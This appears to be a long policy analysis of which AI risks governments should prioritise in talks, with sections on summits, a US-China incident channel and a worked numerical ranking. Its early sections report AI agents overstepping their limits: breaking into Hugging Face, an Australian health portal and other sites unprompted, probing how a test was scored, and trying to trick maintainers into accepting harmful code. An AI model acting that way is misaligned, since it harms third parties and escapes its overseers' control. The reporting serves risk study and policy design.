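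*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then investigated unusual activity on its own network, but learned it was behind the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, which Fortune (2026) notes was limited to the period from 7 to 13 July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI gave a somewhat different account of the motive, although both organisations had access to detailed records.

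Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate the attack. Filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests to analyse the attack records, because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would normally take days. A government that wants to restrict open-weight models because they help attackers should also consider what defenders would lose.

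The clearest cross-border case involved Australia. On 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a national health database. He called it the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents* (Sandle, 2026) describes the target more narrowly, as a non-public portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Australia began an urgent review.

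Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) cites a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into or tried to break into government and university websites unprompted. In the May case, the agent's assignment was only to retrieve data. This makes it more troubling in one respect than the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI had told its models to hack something and they hacked the wrong target.

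Developers other than OpenAI have had this problem too. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, links the Australian case to breaches involving Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had gained access to three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems.

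AI agents have also gone outside their permitted limits in government tests. Kurir reports that this happened in 10 of the 122 hacking exercises AISI ran in July, or about 8%. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainers of a real public software project into accepting harmful code. AISI stopped the tests and found no damage. It had deliberately altered some safeguards for the exercise, so the 8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents exceed their limits in everyday use.

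Some security specialists think the incidents are less novel than they sound. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons of the Hugging Face breach are old ones about isolating risky software and guarding credentials, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Both points are fair and suggest that ordinary security work would prevent many such incidents. But an agent that shut down a hospital would do serious harm even if it wasn't trying to.

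### How the issues do on the tests

The evidence of AI uplift is strongest for cyberattacks, where it includes named victims and stolen documents. A laboratory trial of AI's contribution to biological weapons had an uncertain result, and no public trial exists for nuclear weapons. The evidence on unintended intrusions by AI systems is just as direct as that for cyberattacks, and some of it comes from companies that had good reason to play the incidents down.

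The harm so far has been modest: the disclosed AI intrusions have exposed data and taken up organisations' time and money, but none is known to have killed anyone. NotPetya, probably the worst cyberattack on record, did not use AI. Russian military hackers aimed this destructive program at Ukraine in 2017, and it spread around the world, doing about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

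Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the yearly chance of another NotPetya from 10% to 30%. That adds 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion, in expected harm each year. An outbreak costing $1 trillion, the threshold in the biology survey, would do a hundred times as much damage as NotPetya. Raising its yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.7%, as in that survey's more alarming case, adds $4 billion a year. The two issues are therefore fairly close if one counts only the smallest outbreaks in the survey, but the biological harm is far larger if one includes a pandemic that kills millions. Defenders could also reduce the harm from cyberattacks by using the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

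Governments carry out deliberate cyberattacks themselves, so an agreement to stop would be hard to reach and harder to keep. In 2015 UN member states endorsed voluntary norms against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but attacks have continued. In autumn 2026 France accused Iran of cyberattacks on refrigeration in supermarkets and blood banks, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Google*. Narrower promises may work a little better. Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and Chinese intrusions into American companies fell for a time. However, the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

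Accidental intrusions are a more promising subject. Rival governments could agree on how developers should isolate dangerous tests, how quickly companies must report an AI system's escape, and when one government should warn another. They could also partly check whether a promise to warn is kept, since the victim may find evidence of the intrusion in its own records and ask why no warning came.

It is less clear whether an international agreement would add much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American, so the United States could prevent many of these accidents by regulating its own companies. If it did, the removable share, r, would be low. But Australia cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. If the United States chooses not to regulate, or if Chinese developers begin to have similar accidents, other countries' safety will depend much more on an agreement.

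### When loss of control would outrank weapons

Loss of control, as defined at the outset, includes the Hugging Face breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, defines it more narrowly as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely this outcome is.

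The July incident does not change that judgement, because Hugging Face detected and removed the agents with its own staff and tools, and OpenAI could still switch off its own models. Loss of control in the narrower sense would deserve a higher place than biological or nuclear weapons only if future systems could keep running while capable people tried to stop them, and did so without instructions, in ordinary use as well as in tests with the safeguards off. The systems would also need access to enough money, machines or people to do harm on the scale of an epidemic or a war, and states would need to be able to reduce the danger through an agreement.

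People who expect extreme outcomes need only a tiny probability to reach this ranking. In the biology section, the higher estimate of the harm that AI might add was 40,000 expected deaths a year. With a little over eight billion people alive, a yearly chance of about 1 in 200,000 that AI kills everyone gives the same number. Nobody can tell from evidence whether the true chance is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 20 million, and the second figure would make the expected harm a hundred times smaller, so the product V mostly reflects a guess.

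In a 22 November essay quoted by VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. His argument depends largely on assuming that such a system exists. Few would feel confident about restraining one, but the assumption doesn't show that anyone will soon build it.

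Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the link between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people can limit what a very capable system can do, much as they limit other dangerous technology, by monitoring it, restricting its access and building in ways to shut it down. The Hugging Face case gives this view mixed support. Monitoring and restricted access eventually stopped the agents, but these safeguards had already failed at a leading AI company that knew it was testing agents that could hack.

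*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, raised a different doubt about claims that AI systems scheme against their users. It compared these claims with early research on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. The criticism was reasonable for the contrived experiments of the time. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they had real victims, although they do not show that any system wanted power or survival. They give more reason to expect that future systems will ignore limits while pursuing ordinary tasks, but provide almost no evidence about whether people could regain control of a system that resisted.

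### Why an accident can look like an attack

Investigators usually need weeks or months to establish who carried out a cyberattack, because attackers work through other people's computers and may leave false clues. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after it struck. Google found comments in Russian in the criminals' system it reported in November 2026, but these show little beyond the language somebody typed, and Google did not name a known group.

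Sometimes officials cannot tell whether there has been an attack. On 13 November 2026, a communications failure stopped flights across the United States for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Asked that day whether a cyberattack or rogue AI was responsible, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said it appeared to be a mechanical failure but that "nothing" was "completely certain", according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*.

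The next day the head of the Federal Aviation Administration said he saw "zero evidence" of anything nefarious or related to AI, according to The Tribune's *Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage*. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the crash. But two days after the failure, the transportation secretary had not fully ruled out a cyberattack, and the FBI was helping with the investigation, according to Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*. American officials had full access to the equipment and the staff who ran it, which a government investigating an intrusion from abroad does not have.

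### A hospital in Chengdu

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that US-China talks on AI incidents would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an AI company in California loses track of an agent it is testing on a Friday morning, and such an attack hits a hospital in Chengdu, where it is 2 a.m. on Saturday. Doctors cannot open patients' records, ambulances go to other hospitals, and one patient dies on the way.

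| | What China needs to know | What the United States needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whether equipment failed or an intruder shut it down | Whether any American company has an agent it cannot account for |
| Spread | Which other hospitals the intruder has reached | Whether copies of the agent are still running, and who can stop them |
| Intent | Whether an American official ordered the attack | Whether any American agency was working in the same network |
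| Response | Whether it can trust technical help from abroad | Whether China is preparing to retaliate |

In the first hour, the hospital's staff know only that the computers have stopped. By the third hour, technicians have found an intruder whose traffic comes from rented machines in Singapore. Some evidence suggests an American AI model is involved, but anyone can rent one, including Chinese criminals. Officials in Beijing also know that American spies are interested in Chinese networks. If the two countries are quarrelling over Taiwan that week, the officials will find a deliberate attack more plausible than an AI model that escaped from a test.

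The US government may not know any more than the Chinese government does. The White House can ask its military and intelligence agencies whether they were responsible, which takes time, but it cannot say that an American company caused the accident until the company finds out. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the attack ended, even though Hugging Face was a friendly company in the same country.

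A simple denial would do little good. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that the shutdown was an accident and a 60% chance that it was a deliberate attack. Washington would certainly deny ordering an attack if the shutdown was an accident, and would do so 90% of the time if it was deliberate. After a denial, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident would rise only from 40% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 43%.

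Evidence is much more useful if a real attacker would struggle to produce it. If Washington could provide such evidence in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the same calculation puts the probability of an accident at 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.06), or about 84%. Test records that the company had filed with an outside evaluator before the escape would be more convincing than a record of the intrusion, which a deliberate attacker would also have. So would a list of the agent's other victims, especially if it included American organisations that no American agency would have chosen to attack.

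Both governments would have reasons to withhold evidence. The test records might reveal what the company's unreleased model can do, and the hospital's records might show how China monitors its networks. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing about a death. The incident channel that the two governments have agreed to set up could carry the evidence, but only if someone were willing to send it.

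The hospital first needs instructions for shutting the agent out and a warning about which other systems to disconnect. The company could provide both as soon as it recognised its own agent, and the two governments could wait to settle blame until the patients were safe.

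## What governments have put first in their talks

Governments held almost three years of summits before the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI accidents. The record of those years is useful for setting an agenda because it shows what each government was willing to sign, which is often less than its ministers support in speeches. It is incomplete because delegations choose what to reveal about private meetings.

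### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It largely limited the agenda to frontier models and the dangers of deliberate misuse, for example in biology or hacking, and loss of control. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but they took on no binding duties and left out military AI and chip exports.

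China signed but kept equal rights in AI as its first issue. At the opening session, its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the claim to those rights that Xi had made the month before. The most practical result of the summit came on the second day, when the United States, Britain and several allies, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

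At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as the point at which a model would meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. China attended but did not sign the agreement. This was the closest any summit in the series has come to making biological misuse a separate agenda item.

The French hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Vice President Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement included too little on national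 security and on how global governance would work in practice.

India made access and development the themes of the Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, this time including both the United States and China. India got those signatures with a text built around voluntary initiatives, such as a charter for spreading access to AI resources. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

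Between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled and catastrophic misuse nearly disappeared from the main text. Britain invited a small group and India a large one, each host chose its own theme, and the United States changed presidents in between. Given these differences, the change in the text doesn't show that governments studied the danger and found it smaller. The summits are better evidence of what a host can persuade attendees to sign than of what governments fear most.

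### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. American officials told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not open to negotiation, but the Chinese side brought them up anyway.

Each government published its own summary. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Chinese officials said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. Both called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

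A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, while a technology specialist from the National Security Council helped lead the American one. This suggests that the Chinese saw the meeting mainly as part of their relationship with the United States, while the Americans saw it more as a talk about technical risk. Each side's first issue was off limits or unwelcome to the other, which left little to agree on that day. But the two presidents endorsed human control over nuclear use six months later, so a failed first meeting does not rule out a narrower agreement.

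### How the UN asked about priorities

Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the official summary in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies.

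Question 9 of the consultation form asked which of seven themes "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and respondents could choose up to four. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduced the form's questions in its reply. *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), a reply from the campaign group Derechos Digitales, contains the same question. The form did not ask for a ranking, so the UN's order of priorities seems to come from counting how many respondents in each group chose each theme.

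Counting choices can put a theme first even if nobody considers it the most important. Suppose 100 governments reply. All select capacity-building, but only as their fourth choice, and 90 select safety as their first. Capacity-building comes first, by 100 to 90. The form did not record the order of the four choices, so nobody can tell from question 9 whether this happened.

The question also combined what is urgent with what the respondent plans to work on. The OECD explained that its selection "reflects the OECD's potential contribution". Similarly, a ministry in a small country might consider a rogue AI system the worst danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can train civil servants but cannot inspect a laboratory in California.

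Respondents chose whether to take part, so they are not a representative sample. Even if all 193 UN members had replied once each, governments would have sent only about an eighth of the submissions. ITU's release does not give the number of governments that replied or the size of the gap between the themes, so the leading theme could have been ahead by two governments or by fifty.

Some of the difference between governments and other groups may reflect a difference between poorer and richer countries. About two-thirds of UN members belong to the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, whereas companies and well-funded research groups are concentrated in rich countries. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, asked for financing, a plan for capacity-building and a way to track the money, much as a government from the region might. Comparing governments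 with campaigners and companies from the same countries would show how much of the difference remains.

The groups in the consultation answered the same question differently, and the governments' choice matches what many of them say at the UN. This suggests that an organiser who gave capacity-building no time would lose many governments' support. But the form offered no option for biological weapons, nuclear command or chip controls, and the General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to non-military AI, so the result cannot show how governments would rank the main security issues.

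### What came out of the UN Dialogue

The organisers gave safety and capacity-building separate sessions rather than choosing between them. They also included sessions on the opportunities and effects of AI and on human rights and human oversight. They put open AI models under "bridging AI divides", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That placement favours discussing who can use these models over whether their developers should release them, though open-weight models raise both questions.

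Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

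The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, published a summary; governments did not negotiate a binding text. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise and wide effects; gaps in capacity between countries; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for cooperation. Safety from misuse or loss of control is not one of the four, although safety had its own session and most non-government groups had put it first.

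The summary reflects the chairs' judgement, and another pair of chairs might have drawn a different list from the same speeches. But it is unsurprising that they listed child protection and not loss of control. Few governments have reason to oppose protecting children, and each can act on it at home without first agreeing with others on how powerful future AI will be.

In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July. The General Assembly has so far provided for one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some governments want much more. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan's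 position suggests that a limit on frontier AI could win support from developing countries if it came with guaranteed access to the technology, though the United States would still object.

### The US-China talks of 2026

By early December, Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the first summit, in Beijing in May, led to a Board of Trade that is working to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. AI came up later, in September, when the two countries' teams discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

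Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in those September meetings. Less than two weeks earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The two positions are compatible, because a government determined to stay ahead can still want to know whether an intrusion was an accident, and an incident channel does not slow its companies down.

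After Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology, suggesting that diplomats negotiated the wording line by line. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

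Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanges on testing could bring biological misuse into the talks without a separate negotiation, because two governments that compare how they test models would sooner or later have to discuss which dangerous abilities they test for. In the same speech, Bessent said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China's economy, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports.

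Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the leaders still talked warmly for an hour and the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough followed.

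| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round, as announced in September | By November | In November |
| AI at the Shenzhen meeting | Trump favoured minimal safeguards, and Bessent reported an understanding on military decisions | Greater cooperation on AI, which should remain under human control |
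| Chips at the time of that meeting | Restrictions on advanced chips would continue | Countermeasures possible if the dispute was not resolved |

The two accounts of Shenzhen differ much more than those of the September agreement. When a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said in his television interview about the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The September wording is still the firmest shared commitment because both governments published it and neither has withdrawn it.

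In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not suspend the AI talks in November over the chip limits. It may value the AI talks for their own sake, or it may have wanted to protect the trade truce and Xi's rapport with Trump. Either way, China has not so far made removing the chip controls a condition for discussing accidents, though that could change if the truce ends in January.

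The next chance for progress is the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is due to host at his family's resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump says Xi will attend. The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, and its three main themes are deregulation, energy and innovation in AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. An agreement on accidents is therefore more likely to come from a private meeting between the two presidents than from the summit.

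### What the incident channel still needs

A hotline between two governments is useful only if one of them knows that something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. American federal policy relies heavily on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but it rules out mandatory licensing. California, however, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, so a report could arrive two weeks after a hospital's computers went down.

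Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules work best when the victim is in China. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the company might not regard this as an incident on its own network. China and the United States would therefore both need to require developers to report when their systems escape, even if the damage is elsewhere.

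The two governments then have to agree on which incidents require one to notify the other. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious harm, which would set a much higher threshold. If the Australian health portal and Hugging Face had been Chinese, both intrusions would have met Triolo's test, but probably neither would have met Chan's.

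A low threshold gives officials practice. Those who exchange several minor notices a year learn whom to call and how honest the other side is. But they may also stop paying attention, or rivals may treat every notice as an admission of incompetence. With a high threshold, officials who have never dealt with each other might exchange their first message during a crisis.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a usable model. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention on early notification. It covers accidents whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety, so a government has to warn its neighbours before it knows how bad the accident is. A similar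 convention for AI could require notice when a developer has lost track of an agent that may have entered computers abroad and could do serious harm there.

An AI channel also needs someone who will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. Triolo suggests that technical staff could run the AI channel from the countries' existing safety institutes or from new regulators. They could deal with a stray AI agent without involving a minister who might decline the call. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, so the staff would need the authority to contact them at any hour.

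The last requirement is that the channel protect secrets, and Triolo thinks its durability depends on this. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they used a well-known cipher so that neither had to show the other its more sensitive encryption. For AI incidents, the harder problem is the content of the message, because a full account could reveal what an unreleased model can do, as in the Chengdu example.

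A first notice could leave that out and give only instructions for containing the agent and the name of someone to call. The two governments could also promise not to publish a notice without consent, since a company will delay sending one if it expects the *Global Times* to publish its admission. Neither measure would help if the intrusion were deliberate, because the government responsible would have no reason to send an honest notice.

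Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary. But staff lists, test messages and a short form for notices would require little more trust than the September agreement did. If the two governments have not settled even these by mid-2027, that would be good evidence that McGuire is right.

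### Pax Silica

The United States has put supply chains first in its talks with countries it considers friendly. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica with a non-binding declaration on securing the materials, factories and equipment behind chips and AI. Washington will not negotiate controls on this hardware with Beijing, but it can work on the hardware with partners through Pax Silica because China is not a member.

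Ten more partners joined at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and the EU. The Netherlands matters because it is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Chile because it is a major producer of copper and lithium. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, which avoided a dispute over whether it could sign as a state.

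The practical work so far is small and specific. The State Department plans to fund a system that verifies where shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs. The system would be tried first at Panama's ports, and other members would adopt it if it worked. The department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The system's records might also help officials notice when chips are shipped somewhere they should not go, although Tanner and colleagues describe its purpose as faster trade.

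Pax Silica has produced projects quickly because its members want similar things and can exclude countries that do not. A mining country gets investment, a chipmaker gets a safer supply and the United States depends less on Chinese minerals. Members do not have to agree on whether AI is dangerous. But a secure chip supply does not stop an AI agent from escaping or a terrorist from misusing a model, so the group's agenda cannot replace a safety agenda. It may even make an agreement with China harder if Beijing sees the group as a way to contain it.

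### What governments sign and what they block

Governments have made the most practical commitments where each can start work alone and none has to give up an advantage, as with the testing agreement at Bletchley, the customs project in Panama and the US-China incident channel. These involved two parties or a small group, and did not address the members' most important disputes. Even these commitments are modest. The US and China, for example, have only agreed to create their channel, and no one has yet tested it in an emergency.

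Broad principles get many more signatures. Talks on catastrophic risk at Bletchley, inclusive AI in Paris and Delhi, and capacity-building at the UN have produced only statements, as have talks on human control over military AI. The lack of progress on capacity-building is surprising, because almost everyone supports it and it threatens no one's security. The difficulty is money, since a text that calls for "sustained investment" does not settle who will invest.

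The United States has been unwilling to negotiate over chip controls in its AI talks with China. It refused to do so in 2024, and in 2026 it tightened the controls in the week of a summit. It has also rejected binding global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it, according to VOA. Washington seems willing to discuss accidents and testing privately with China but unwilling to let a larger body set limits. Beijing seems willing to discuss the same subjects while still demanding access to technology in other settings.

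In the formula V = H × r × a × c, this pattern is most useful for estimating a, the chance of agreement. It supports a fairly high value for finishing the incident channel and a very low one for a US-China deal on chips within the AI dialogue. It is almost no use for estimating c, the chance of compliance, because the commitments are too new or too vague for anyone to have clearly broken them.

The record of talks also doesn't show whether governments could agree on preventing biological misuse. At Seoul, governments discussed thresholds for help with biological weapons, but China did not sign. The September 2026 announcements on AI cover risks and incidents in general, without naming biology. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have offered the other an agreement on screening DNA orders or testing models for dangerous biological knowledge, so the lack of one doesn't mean that either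 would refuse.

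## Putting the issues in order: a worked ranking

The ranking below applies V = H × r × a × c to one draft agreement for each issue. All the numbers are invented. H measures harm over ten years in arbitrary units.

| Issue | Draft agreement | H | r | a | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Countries with DNA suppliers require screening of orders and share methods for testing models | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
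| Nuclear command | Nuclear powers declare rules for software that warns or advises their leaders | 60 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Cyberattack and loss of control | Governments finish the incident channel and make developers isolate dangerous tests and report escapes | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Chip access | The United States loosens its controls, and China accepts limits and inspections on large-scale use | 80 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

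Biology has the largest H because the worst outbreaks would do so much harm, but screening would not stop someone from stealing a pathogen, so r is only 0.2. A chip agreement could remove more harm than any other, since frontier computing contributes to several of the dangers, but the United States refuses to negotiate one. Capacity-building has no row because training civil servants averts little of this harm directly. Its main effect is to make poorer countries more willing to sign the other agreements.

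The nuclear row has the most generous estimates. Its values for a and c are high because they assume rules that each military has its own reasons to keep, such as never basing an alert on a single sensor. But if the militaries would adopt half of these precautions without an agreement, r falls by half and the score drops to 1.7.

### How firm the order is

Changing a single estimate can reorder the table. If the biological agreement removed only half as much harm, biology would score 2.0 and fall to third. If the chance of a chip agreement rose from 5% to 35%, chips would score 4.2 and come first. Offering access to technology might bring more countries into the biological agreement, and if that raised the chance of agreement to 60%, biology would score 6.0.

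Suppose that each input is within a factor of 1.5 of its true value about two-thirds of the time, and that the errors are independent. Comparing two issues involves eight inputs, so the typical error in the ratio of their scores is √8 × ln 1.5, or about 1.15, on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about three. Biology leads nuclear command by a factor of only 1.2, so the chance that it belongs ahead is about 56%. It leads chips by a factor of 6.7, for a chance of about 95%. These figures are rough, because the calculation treats all inputs alike, and a probability of 0.9 cannot be 1.5 times too low. The top three issues are close to a tie, and chips come last as long as 5% is a fair estimate of the chance of a deal.

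An organiser also needs to know where extra effort would do the most good. Each extra percentage point in the chance of agreement is worth H × r × c ÷ 100, which is 0.12 for chips, 0.10 for biology, 0.04 for nuclear command and 0.03 for cyberattack and loss of control. Chips are last in the table but gain the most from each extra point, so they would deserve the most of a minister's time if that time moved all four chances equally. It probably does not, given Washington's refusal to negotiate. DNA screening looks like a better use of it, because Washington and Beijing have apparently not tried it.

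### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

If two delegations would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, their dispute is about values. Most arguments over r, a and c are about facts, even when those facts aren't yet known. A large laboratory trial with 2026 models would change estimates of biological harm, and a government can ask Beijing to find out whether it would accept DNA screening.

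H is harder because it mixes the two. Suppose 90 of the 100 units of biological harm come from outbreaks with less than a 1% chance in any year. A delegation that declines to plan around such remote events counts only the other 10 units and gets a score of 0.4, which puts biology last, below chips, even if the delegation accepts every forecast. A delegation that gives great weight to people not yet born would raise the score for loss of control, possibly far above the others.

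The single figure of 80 for chips doesn't show that the United States and China disagree about what counts as harm. American officials regard more computing power for China's military as part of the danger, while Chinese officials regard the export controls as part of it. Better evidence on how much power chips confer would narrow the dispute, but the two governments would still want opposite outcomes.

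### Easy issues first or hard ones first

Negotiators can start with an issue ranked below the top. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that Washington and Beijing may want to pick something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because early results build trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that "the low-hanging fruit" in AI is a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

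The Cold War offers some support for this. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to transmit, translate and decode. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June and signed the limited test ban in August. But an easy agreement can also reduce the political pressure needed for a harder one. Both governments kept testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. With less fallout in the air, the public had less reason to demand a full ban. The UN General Assembly did not adopt one until 1996, and it is still not in force.

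Delay can also do harm, as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks showed. Washington and Moscow planned to begin these talks on missiles in 1968, but the United States postponed them after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and they began in November 1969. By then, American engineers had started testing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both arsenals kept growing.

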